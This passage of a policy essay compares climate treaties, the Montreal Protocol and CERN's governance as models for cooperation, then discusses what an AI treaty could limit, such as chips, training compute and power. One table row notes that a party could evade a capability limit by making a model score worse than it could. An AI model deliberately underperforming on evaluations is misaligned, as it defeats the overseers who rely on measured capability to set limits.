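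The four-member treaty produces a total gain of 1,160 for the world, only 4% of the 29,000 it would gain if all 100 states cut. If all the states have joined, a penalty of 7 for leaving makes a state indifferent between staying and leaving, so a slightly higher penalty keeps them in.

The number of states in a stable treaty depends on how much each cut benefits every state. If the benefit to each state is only 1, the stable treaty has about ten members, but their cuts are worth less. If the benefit is more than 10, a state gains from cutting even when it acts alone, so no treaty is necessary. A treaty with many members therefore doesn't necessarily achieve much.

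Barrett (1994) also considered states that interact repeatedly and can punish a defector by polluting more for a while. This would hurt the punishers too, so they might prefer to forgive the defector and start again. Barrett counted only agreements that withstand this temptation. He concluded that in both models, treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

The model assumes that states are identical, but China, the United States, India and the European Union produce about half the world's greenhouse gases, so an agreement among those four could matter a great deal. The model also leaves out voters, reputation and the price of solar panels, all of which influence governments. Still, it explains why a nearly universal treaty can require so little, and why a demanding one such as Kyoto loses members.

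*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites a survey by Hovi and colleagues that lists three things a climate treaty must give states an incentive to do: join with a deep commitment, stay in, and comply. The United States did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada withdrew from it, and its penalty for non-compliance was easy to escape. The Paris Agreement got states to join by letting them choose their own commitments, but that left nothing to make those commitments deep.

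Shortly before the Paris conference, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge and review in an experiment, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts. Groups of volunteers set a collective target, made individual pledges and then decided how much to contribute. Some groups also reviewed one another's choices. According to Barrett's summary, review raised targets and, indirectly, pledges, but not contributions. A laboratory game leaves out voters and campaigners who might press a government to keep its pledge, so the result gives reason to doubt Paris but doesn't prove that it fails.

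### How the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 countries adopted a framework convention on ozone in Vienna, and British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

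Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialised members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. The parties then tightened the limits as the science and the substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The parties can speed up the schedule for chemicals already on the treaty's list without a new round of ratifications.

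The 1990 meeting also created a fund, paid for by richer states, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join without such help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since paid out more than $4 billion.

The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries outside it. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and later could not sell to them either, and restrictions on products containing CFCs followed. This discouraged free-riding, because a country that stayed out risked losing both supplies and customers. The rules also dealt with leakage because, as *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out, manufacturers could not move to a non-member country and keep selling to members.

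Trade restrictions can turn the choice in Barrett's example into an assurance game, in which a state prefers to join only if enough others do. Without them, joining leaves a state 7 worse off, because its cut costs 10 and brings it 3. Suppose each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.14. An outsider then loses 0.14*k* when there are *k* members, so a state prefers to join once there are more than 50. Below that number, it has little reason to join.

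A state that joins an environmental treaty early risks paying to cut pollution while most other states stay out. The Montreal Protocol reduced that risk by taking effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC use in 1986 had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989, and every UN member eventually ratified it.

### Results, a violation and an extension

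The 2022 scientific assessment by UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization found that states had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances covered by the Montreal Protocol. It projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. In 2007 Guus Velders and colleagues calculated that the protocol had already done far more to slow warming than Kyoto's first targets would. Barrett calls the protocol the best climate agreement so far.

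The ozone treaty's most serious known violation was discovered in 2018. All countries were supposed to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010, and they reported almost no production. Stephen Montzka and colleagues measured the gas at remote stations and found that its concentration was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, and traced the increase to eastern Asia.

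The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam manufacturers in China that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China's government raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

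Atmospheric measurements revealed the violation that national reports had missed, but this took several years, and the stations could locate the source only because they happened to be downwind of it. Much of the world has no station nearby. The violation also ended without trade penalties. The Chinese government was not committed to the production and had reason to stop it, because the quantities were small and the publicity was embarrassing. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how well the treaty would work against a powerful government that broke the rules on purpose.

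The first replacements for CFCs included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but can trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the parties agreed to cut HFC use by 80–85% by the late 2040s. Scientists estimated that this could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The amendment sets different schedules for richer and poorer countries and includes trade restrictions on non-parties from 2033. The US Senate, which had unanimously opposed Kyoto's approach, approved Kigali in 2022 by 69 to 27. American chemical companies supported the amendment, since several were already selling substitutes.

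### How much of the success was design?

Ozone was a much easier problem. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. By contrast, fossil fuels provide most of the world's energy, and farming and forest clearance add to greenhouse gas emissions almost everywhere. Consumers could buy refrigerators that used a different gas without noticing a difference. Campaigners could also warn of skin cancer, which people already feared.

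The costs and benefits of the two treaties were also very different for the United States, the country whose participation mattered most. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion. The benefits over almost two centuries, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, would be $1,363 billion if the United States acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasted this with an estimate for Kyoto by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in which the United States would pay $325 billion for benefits of $12 billion. All these figures are rough, and many economists now expect much greater damage from climate change. But cutting CFCs alone would have been worthwhile for the United States even if it had cost many times more than the estimate, up to about 65 times as much. In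 Barrett's model, the United States was a state that would cut CFCs without any treaty.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that most of the early cuts in CFC emissions were voluntary. They found that the reductions countries made in the late 1980s fitted a model in which each country acted in its own interest, and that richer countries cut more. On their reading, the original Montreal Protocol mostly recorded what states were already willing to do.

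This argument is persuasive for the first few years but explains less of what happened afterwards. China and India expected to use far more CFCs as they grew richer, and they joined only after the fund was created. Halving CFC use might have suited rich countries anyway, but the treaty went on to eliminate CFCs almost everywhere. The prospect of a binding limit also helped to create the substitutes that later made the limit cheap to meet. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked probable.

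| Design | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Who has limits | All members, with extra time for developing countries | Industrialised members only |
| Treatment of outsiders | Restrictions on trade | None |
| Help for poorer states | A fund for the extra cost of complying | Credits for individual projects |
| Later limits | Tighter schedules and more chemicals | New targets that several states refused |

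The favourable costs probably explain why the United States and other leading producers acted. The fund and the trade restrictions better explain why nearly everyone else followed. The same design probably would not have rescued Kyoto. Barring trade in a few chemicals disrupts little, but almost every product takes energy to make, so restrictions on goods made with fossil fuels would affect most of world trade, and members would be tempted not to impose them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) makes a similar objection to adding strong trade restrictions to a treaty like Kyoto, and recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases. Kigali is an agreement of that kind.

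### Do treaties usually work?

Researchers have also looked for patterns across many treaties. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They combined the 82 better-quality studies in a statistical analysis.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and security mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement was associated with better results in those fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that enforcement could make such treaties more effective.

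The evidence about enforcement is weaker than the evidence of disappointing results. States choose whether to include penalties, and they may accept them mainly where they already expect to comply. Trade treaties also have an advantage largely unrelated to their text, because a country can deny one partner access to its market but not a stable climate. The review could cover only treaties that someone had evaluated statistically, which is hard to do when nearly every state joins, as with the Montreal Protocol. The figure of 250,000 treaties often cited with the finding is an estimate of how many exist, not how many the review examined.

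### Adding a penalty

Nordhaus (2015) proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not those goods caused much pollution. The tariff would serve as the penalty required in Barrett's model. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, each choosing whether to join, with carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to attract nearly every region at a carbon price of $25, but at $100 even a 10% tariff was not enough.

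The simulation assumes that members would apply the tariff and that outsiders would not retaliate. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to a shared problem creates at best a coordination game, such as an assurance game. A club that starts too small may damage its members' trade without attracting new members.

No government has set up a club with a general tariff. The nearest thing is the European Union's carbon border charge, which applies to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity from January 2026. European factories must hold permits for the carbon they emit, and importers will have to buy certificates at a matching price, minus any carbon price the producer has paid abroad. The EU is phasing the charge in by 2034 while it withdraws the free permits its own factories receive.

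The charge mainly addresses leakage, since a factory gains less by moving abroad if it still has to pay for carbon when it sells to Europe. It is a weak penalty for free-riding. If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the carbon price is €75, the full charge would be €150 a tonne. But a country that sells 4% of its steel to Europe would pay an average of only €6 on each tonne it makes. It could reduce even that by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

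The EU's carbon border charge gives exporting countries a reason to tax carbon themselves, because they then keep the revenue. Turkey and India have been preparing carbon markets, although both had other reasons to do so. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. That August, in a trade deal with the United States, the EU promised to look for ways to apply the charge more flexibly.

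## How does CERN work, and why did its members cooperate?

Free-riding has weakened the climate treaties, but CERN has had much less trouble with it. In over seventy years only two member states have left, and one of them later rejoined.

### Why Europe wanted a shared laboratory

A particle accelerator speeds up particles with electric fields and steers them with magnets. When the particles collide, some of their energy turns into new particles, and heavier ones take more energy to make. Most large accelerators are rings. For a proton moving close to the speed of light, the energy a ring can reach is roughly

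energy (GeV) ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field (tesla) × bending radius (metres)

A GeV is a billion electronvolts, slightly more than the energy needed to create one proton at rest. CERN designed its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), for a magnetic field of 8.33 tesla and a bending radius of 2,804 m, which gives about 7,000 GeV. Doubling that energy would require magnets twice as strong or a ring twice as wide, so higher energies tend to cost a lot more.

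American laboratories led particle physics after the Second World War. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski (1961) recalls that Europeans saw the need for new equipment by 1947, when an accelerator in California began to produce discoveries. By about 1950, no European country seemed willing to pay for a competitive machine alone. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to America before the war, and others were leaving for better equipment. Some politicians also wanted joint projects to bring recent enemies together.

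The UN Atomic Energy Commission, where the Baruch Plan failed, helped connect these two groups. Its work had put physicists in daily contact with diplomats, and some of them, including Oppenheimer, privately discussed what governments could do together. In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed an international research institution in a message to a conference in Lausanne, without saying what it should study.

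Governments would pay for research connected with atomic energy, but they wanted to keep much of it secret. High-energy particle physics was related closely enough to atomic energy to attract money, and they could share it because it was sufficiently removed from uranium fission. The American physicist Isidor Rabi publicly supported the idea of a joint European laboratory at a meeting of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, in June 1950. American physicists also shared a new method of focusing particle beams, invented at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1952, which let CERN plan an accelerator of 20–30 GeV instead of about 10. The historian John Krige has argued that the US government encouraged CERN partly for strategic reasons, since open research would strengthen Western European science without spreading weapons technology.

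The founders asked for very little at first. Italy, France and Belgium pledged about $10,000 between them, and in 1951 UNESCO's advisers proposed spending up to $250,000 on plans that every member could use freely. Eleven governments agreed in February 1952. Eastern European countries did not reply to their invitation, and Britain contributed money but formally remained an observer. The planning council chose Geneva over sites near Copenhagen, Paris and Arnhem, and over 70% of Geneva's voters approved.

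Twelve states signed the permanent Convention on 1 July 1953. It could take effect only when at least seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland, and those states covered at least 75% of the budget. This protected early members from having to pay for a laboratory that few others joined. Ratification took until 29 September 1954, but staff had already started digging that May. The main accelerator began working in November 1959, ahead of a similar one at Brookhaven.

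Kowarski attributes this speed to a specific and ambitious goal, scientists' involvement in the planning from the start, and small early commitments. He helped found CERN and wrote his account for the organization, so it may flatter the founders. His point about small commitments is still persuasive, because a government unsure whether its neighbours would pay risked little by taking the next step.

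### What members agreed to

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to "pure scientific and fundamental" nuclear research and closely related work. CERN may not do work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

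Each member sends up to two delegates to the Council, usually an official and a scientist, but has one vote. A simple majority settles most questions. Approving the budget takes two-thirds of the members voting, and admitting a new member takes a unanimous vote. Contributions depend on each member's average national income over three years. A state that falls far enough behind on its payments loses its vote, and the Council can expel a state that breaks its obligations. Any member may leave at the end of the financial year after it gives notice, unless it has agreed to stay in a particular programme for longer.

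The Convention gives CERN no power over research elsewhere. A member can withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1957 and France its first atomic bomb in 1960, while both were members, and CERN had no say in either programme. Members also kept building their own accelerators. CERN pools research but has never verified or limited anyone's work, which matters for proposals to copy it for AI.

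### Who pays and who decides

CERN has 25 member states, all European except Israel, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Eleven more countries are associate members, which pay less and cannot vote. Japan and the United States are observers on matters concerning the LHC. CERN has about 3,700 employees and more than 12,400 visiting scientists, who work for institutions in over 80 countries.

CERN's income in 2025 was CHF 1,438 million, about 85% of it from members' regular contributions, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). It spent CHF 1,398 million and put another CHF 60 million into its pension fund, leaving an accumulated deficit of CHF 220 million. For 2026, CERN divides the members' contributions as follows.

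| Members | Share of contributions | CHF million | Council votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 252 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 186 | 1 |
| France | 13.0% | 160 | 1 |
| Italy | 9.6% | 119 | 1 |
| Spain | 7.0% | 86 | 1 |
| The other 20 | 34.9% | 430 | 20 |

If all 25 members vote, 17 can pass a budget. The 17 smallest contributors together pay less than 23% of the total. In principle they could approve spending that the other eight would mostly have to fund, but in practice they don't. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN in the 1990s, explains in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) that small contributors had a tacit understanding not to outvote the large ones on important financial matters.

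In 1991, when CERN had 16 members, the Council made that understanding more formal by requiring Finance Committee recommendations to have the support of members paying 55% of contributions, as well as the usual majority of states. The Council later raised the figure to 70%, although some routine matters now need only 51%. Germany and Britain together pay more than 35% of contributions, so they could block a recommendation that needs 70%. Members still prefer to negotiate until they reach consensus, and delegates traditionally meet over dinner before Council sessions to discuss what would be best for CERN as a whole.

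### Sharing one machine

The LHC is in a 27 km circular tunnel under the French-Swiss border. It sends two beams of protons in opposite directions and makes them collide at four points, where detectors record what comes out. CERN built and runs the collider, while separate collaborations of universities and institutes built and run the detectors and analyse the data. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on the project over a decade, according to Chatham House.

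ATLAS and CMS are the two largest collaborations. ATLAS has about 180 institutions in some 40 countries. Each institution takes on particular tasks, such as making one layer of a detector or writing the software that reads it. The institutions and their funding agencies list these tasks, with their value, in a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, so nobody can sue an institution for delivering late. The funding agencies meet regularly to review progress and costs, and a committee of outside scientists checks the technical work.

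This works without legal penalties largely because each institute has its own reasons to deliver. Its physicists need a working detector to get data and their colleagues' cooperation to publish, and everyone in the collaboration knows who is responsible for a missing part. An institute that fails to deliver therefore damages its own research and its reputation with people it hopes to work with for decades. The arrangement is self-enforcing in much the same way as restraint in an assurance game.

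CERN paid about 14% of the cost of building ATLAS and 20% of the cost of CMS. In 2025, excluding upgrades, it spent CHF 125 million on running and maintaining the collider and CHF 63 million on the four main experiments combined.

The detectors produce far more data than CERN could analyse alone. Electronics and software discard most collisions within moments, but the LHC experiments still recorded 252 petabytes in 2025, and CERN now holds more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of their data. CERN stores the raw data and does the first processing. A worldwide network, the LHC Computing Grid, then copies the data to large national centres, while smaller centres at universities run simulations and analyses. Members of a collaboration can use the grid wherever they work.

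The ATLAS and CMS experiments look for many of the same things, but they use detectors of different designs and analyse their data separately. When both announced in July 2012 that they had found a new particle, later confirmed as a Higgs boson, each result was a check on the other. A single detector would have been cheaper, but no other laboratory could have repeated its measurement, because none had a suitable collider.

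Sharing work between countries also means that a delay in one can hold up work in another. The LHC is due to restart in 2030 after an upgrade that will allow it to produce many more collisions. CERN reports that American laboratories have been late in making one kind of component for the upgrade, which has held up assembly in Canada. It also reports that slow contracting has delayed magnets from Japan.

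### Why the members stayed

No member wanted to build such a machine alone. The experience of the United States suggests that even a very rich country can find this hard. It began a collider in Texas with a planned ring of 87 km, but Congress cancelled the project in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. By then the estimated total cost had risen from $4.4 billion to around $11 billion. Congress had to approve the money every year, whereas CERN's members have treaty obligations to pay. Llewellyn Smith adds that historians partly blame almost constant reviews by the US Department of Energy, and that CERN has had only one major review of its management. CERN could also reuse a tunnel it had dug for an earlier collider to house the LHC.

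Cost alone does not explain why small members stay. In the earlier example of two states sharing an accelerator, neither gained by backing out, because the machine then wouldn't exist. With 25 members, the laboratory could survive a small member's departure. If Estonia left, the others could keep the same budget by paying 0.2% more, and Estonian physicists could still read the results. Replacing Britain's contribution would require the others to pay 18% more. Only the largest members can be fairly sure that leaving would damage the laboratory.

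But CERN can keep some benefits for the countries that pay. Its papers are free to everyone, while its jobs and contracts go mainly to people and companies from member countries. Associate members get a limited share. When Ireland joined as an associate in October 2025, its citizens became eligible for some fixed-term posts and its companies could bid for contracts, according to Control Design's *Ireland becomes associate member state of CERN*. Ireland pays about CHF 1.8 million for this in 2026. New full members also pay towards equipment that earlier members bought. Slovenia's special contribution was CHF 4.1 million, 1.25 times its full annual payment.

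Non-members can take part in CERN if they contribute to it. The United States contributed $531 million to building the LHC and its detectors, and American physicists form one of the largest national groups working on them. While CERN was building the collider, a non-European country that gave at least CHF 15 million could become an observer with a say in decisions about it.

Members get some of their money back through contracts. CERN puts its 2025 purchasing at CHF 633 million, including purchases for experiments with outside funds. To see whether a country gets its share, CERN divides its percentage of contracts by its percentage of contributions. A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 7% of the contracts scores 0.7. CERN calls any country below 1 "poorly balanced".

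Suppose a company from a well-balanced country makes the lowest bid for some magnets, at CHF 1 million. CERN may invite the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced countries to match that price, provided their own bids were no more than 20% higher. A company that bid CHF 1.15 million could win the contract by dropping to CHF 1 million, but one that bid CHF 1.25 million would not be invited. This rule shifts contracts towards countries that have received too few, without CERN paying more than the lowest bid.

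The research also gave governments little reason to compete. Nobody expected a new particle to be useful in a weapon or a product, so a member lost nothing by sharing the results with its neighbours. CERN (2026) counts 160,860 scientific and technical publications from its research between 1989 and 2024. Some of CERN's work did turn out to be enormously valuable, such as the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there in 1989. CERN gave up its rights to the software in 1993. But governments hadn't foreseen the Web when they agreed to share, and its value came from the tools physicists used, not from particle physics.

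A comparison with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, supports this explanation. Five of CERN's founders and Luxembourg set it up in 1957, partly to develop nuclear reactors. Reactors had commercial value, and France also linked its nuclear industry to its weapons programme. Governments favoured their own designs and companies, and by the late 1960s they could not agree on a joint multi-year research programme. The same five countries cooperated well on particle physics at CERN during this period. The two organisations differed in other ways, but the comparison is better evidence than CERN's success alone that cooperation is easier when the results have little commercial or military use.

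### The contrast with ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows that building a costly shared machine can go much less smoothly than it has at CERN. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006, when they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to begin in 2016. Cost estimates now exceed €20 billion. Under a schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039.

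CERN's members pay their regular contributions in cash, and CERN buys what it needs. ITER's members mostly supply finished components, because each wants its own industry to learn to make them. Llewellyn Smith says splitting some large components between countries has caused technical problems and raised costs, since every supplier has to set up its own production. For example, Europe and South Korea each make sections of the chamber that will hold the hot gas, and engineers had to repair sections that did not fit together closely enough to weld.

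Shared manufacturing only partly explains ITER's troubles. Nobody has built a fusion reactor of that size before, while CERN had decades of experience with smaller accelerators when it started on the LHC. Even so, a 2001 review found that the LHC would cost about CHF 480 million more than planned, and the collider started in 2008 instead of 2005. A faulty electrical connection then stopped it for more than a year.

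### Disputes over money, Russia and the next collider

CERN's worst early dispute was over a much larger accelerator that physicists proposed in the 1960s. Several countries wanted it on their own territory, and in 1968 Britain refused to take part. John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the project, proposed building it beside the existing laboratory and using the older accelerator to supply its particles. This cut the cost and ended the competition over sites, and Britain joined. In 1971, members amended the Convention so that states could choose which programmes to support, as long as they took part in at least one of the basic ones.

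The two countries that left CERN, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, did so mainly because of the cost. Spain returned in 1983. Later in the 1980s, Britain considered leaving but stayed on condition that outsiders review CERN's management. At about the same time, CERN changed how it calculated contributions, because members whose economies had weakened were still being charged based on averages that included more prosperous years. In 1996 Germany, which was paying for reunification, pressed for savings, and the Council cut members' contributions while CERN was building the LHC.

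Austria's science minister announced in May 2009 that the country would leave CERN and spend its contribution, about 2% of CERN's budget, on other research. Scientists protested, and the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks. Austria's departure would hardly have hurt the LHC, so the episode suggests that a country's own physicists can do more to keep it in CERN than its importance to the project does.

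Politics caused a more lasting break with Russia. During the Cold War CERN kept up links with Soviet scientists, and Russia later became an observer and contributed to the LHC. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and decided not to renew cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, which ended in 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutions lost access unless they moved to an institution elsewhere, and CERN had to replace about CHF 40 million of planned Russian contributions to the LHC upgrade. Some physicists and the Ukrainian government criticised CERN for keeping its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow. ITER has kept Russia as a full member, partly because the reactor needs Russian components.

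Members now have to decide what should follow the LHC. The leading proposal is the Future Circular Collider, which would need a new tunnel about 91 km long. Its first machine would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, to study the Higgs boson more precisely. A feasibility study in 2025 estimated the cost at about CHF 15 billion. Spread over 12 years, that is CHF 1.25 billion a year, slightly more than all members' current annual contributions to CERN combined.

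Supporters argue that CERN needs a new flagship machine by the 2040s to keep its expertise and its lead. Critics reply that no theory guarantees a major discovery at the energies the machine would reach, and that it could take money from smaller experiments. A German official said in 2024 that Germany could not afford the plan as it stood. This is a serious objection because Germany pays a fifth of CERN's budget. Private donors have since pledged €860 million, about 5% of the cost.

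The group preparing Europe's strategy for particle physics nevertheless recommended the electron–positron collider as CERN's next large machine. CERN reports that the group did not rank the alternatives, because the best one would depend on why the project had failed. The group advised considering a reduced version of the collider first. The Council is due to decide in about 2028 whether to build the collider.

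## What could an AI treaty count?

The nuclear and climate treaties limit things that governments can count, such as kilograms of plutonium, missile launchers and tonnes of carbon dioxide. CERN is no precedent for this because it has never limited anyone's research. An AI treaty would also need something countable to limit, and the choice would affect how parties tried to get round it. For example, after SALT I limited launchers, both superpowers put more warheads on each missile.

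| Quantity | Why negotiators might choose it | How a party could keep to the limit and still advance |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | They are physical objects from very few factories | Use faster chips, or run them for longer |
| Training compute | Developers can calculate it before they start | Find better algorithms, or spend more compute when using the model |
| Data-centre power | Outsiders can estimate it | Use chips that do more per watt |
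| Measured capability | It is closest to the danger itself | Make a model score worse than it could |
| Model weights | They are what a thief or a user needs | Copy the file |

### How many chips does a large training run take?

The number of chips depends on the total operations, the speed of each chip and the length of the run:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

Finishing a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would take about 320,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a standard unit. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but this estimate assumes perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. At 1.4 kW each, including cooling and networking, the chips would draw 450 MW, roughly as much as 370,000 American homes.

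Newer chips are about 2.5 times as fast. If each does 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice and draws 2 kW, the same run takes about 130,000 chips and 260 MW.

Better algorithms reduce these numbers further. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. Progress may now be faster. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks efficiency accounts for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. The last row of the table therefore assumes a fivefold gain.

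| To get the result of a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 90 days | H100s | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 130,000 chips, 260 MW |
| Two years later, if efficiency triples yearly | 36,000 chips, 50 MW | 14,000 chips, 29 MW |
| Two years later, if efficiency grows fivefold yearly | 13,000 chips, 18 MW | 5,000 chips, 10 MW |

The IAEA can use the same significant quantity of plutonium for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. A compute threshold would have to fall by a factor of nine in two years to keep blocking the same result, and how an agreement could revise its thresholds is a separate problem. A power threshold would also have to fall. A 450 MW site is hard to hide, but many ordinary data centres draw 29 MW.

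Governments already use training compute in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, and EU guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). These thresholds trigger obligations but do not limit how much compute developers can use.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a cap on compute, and they distinguish the total operations in a training run from the speed of the machine. Proposals often set the speed limit at 10²⁰ operations a second, about the full capacity of 100,000 H100s. But a cluster of that size could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days, so a speed limit only delays a patient developer. Memory speed and the links between chips also affect what a cluster can train, but Al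 Ramiah and colleagues think these are too complicated to serve as the trigger and would use them in follow-up investigations.

A cap on the number of chips would miss even more. According to an Epoch AI analysis cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, using more chips accounts for only about 40% of the growth in training compute. Longer training runs account for about 33%, and better chips for the other 27%.

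### Chips beside fissile material

Chips have much the same role in AI as fissile material has in a bomb. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls them the most important physical input to AI. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them.

| Feature | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
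| Scarcity | 8 kg of plutonium may be enough for a bomb | A frontier run takes a hundred thousand chips or more |
| Production | About a dozen countries can enrich uranium | One company makes nearly all the leading chips |
| Detectability | It gives off radiation and leaves traces | Idle chips have no signature, but large clusters need a lot of power and cooling |
| Civilian use | Most reactors run on uranium that needs further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb | The same chips train frontier models and run ordinary services |
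| Shelf life | Half of any plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years | Better chips displace them within several years |

AI chips are easier to track than nuclear material, partly because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC depends on lithography machines that only one Dutch firm sells, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips use. Pakistan built its own centrifuge plant, but China has spent far more on chipmaking and its factories still trail TSMC's. Chips are also separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so counting them is more like counting fuel rods than weighing plutonium powder.

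Chips are also harder to hide than plutonium because of the amounts involved. A state can hide 8 kg of plutonium in a small room. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kg, so 320,000 chips in their servers weigh over 5,000 tonnes and cost around $10 billion. This advantage shrinks if a dangerous run requires fewer chips.

The most serious difference between uranium and AI chips is in their civilian use. Most countries can do without highly enriched uranium and still have nuclear power, whereas a country that gave up AI chips would give up the commercial services that run on them. Inspectors can also measure how far uranium has been enriched, and so how close it is to weapons grade, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements covering technologies that, like AI chips, are both widely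 used and hard to tell apart by purpose.

Because chips have short lives and total capacity is growing quickly, a treaty that registered new chips at the factory could soon cover most of the world's compute. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, chips that exist today will provide only about 9% of capacity in two years. This approach works only while production keeps growing. If the treaty also capped production, unregistered old chips would remain a significant share of capacity for longer.

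### Where the chips are

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Much of that computing power no longer comes from Nvidia. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by the same author, estimates that in one quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is six times the computing power needed for the 10²⁷ FLOP run.

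About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A few American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, own a large share of it, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use. Companies also concentrate chips in very large sites. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, was designed for about 1.2 GW, enough to power more than two of the 450 MW runs at once.

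An agreement between the United States and China could cover more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. The two countries would not first have to persuade dozens of other governments, which climate negotiators had to do.

Knowing roughly where the chips are is easier than accounting for all of them. Epoch AI estimates national totals from customs and production data. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 40 million H100s, a plausible figure for late 2026. A 1% error would be 400,000 H100s, more than the 10²⁷ FLOP training run requires. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants. China's share, about a tenth, would be 4 million H100s, enough for a dozen such runs at once. Even a perfect count of chips by country would therefore not show whether a country had exceeded a limit on training.

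### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls, these restrictions apply to sellers, but the US government designed them to keep a rival behind, and China has never agreed to them. They provide the best available evidence on how well anyone can track chips.

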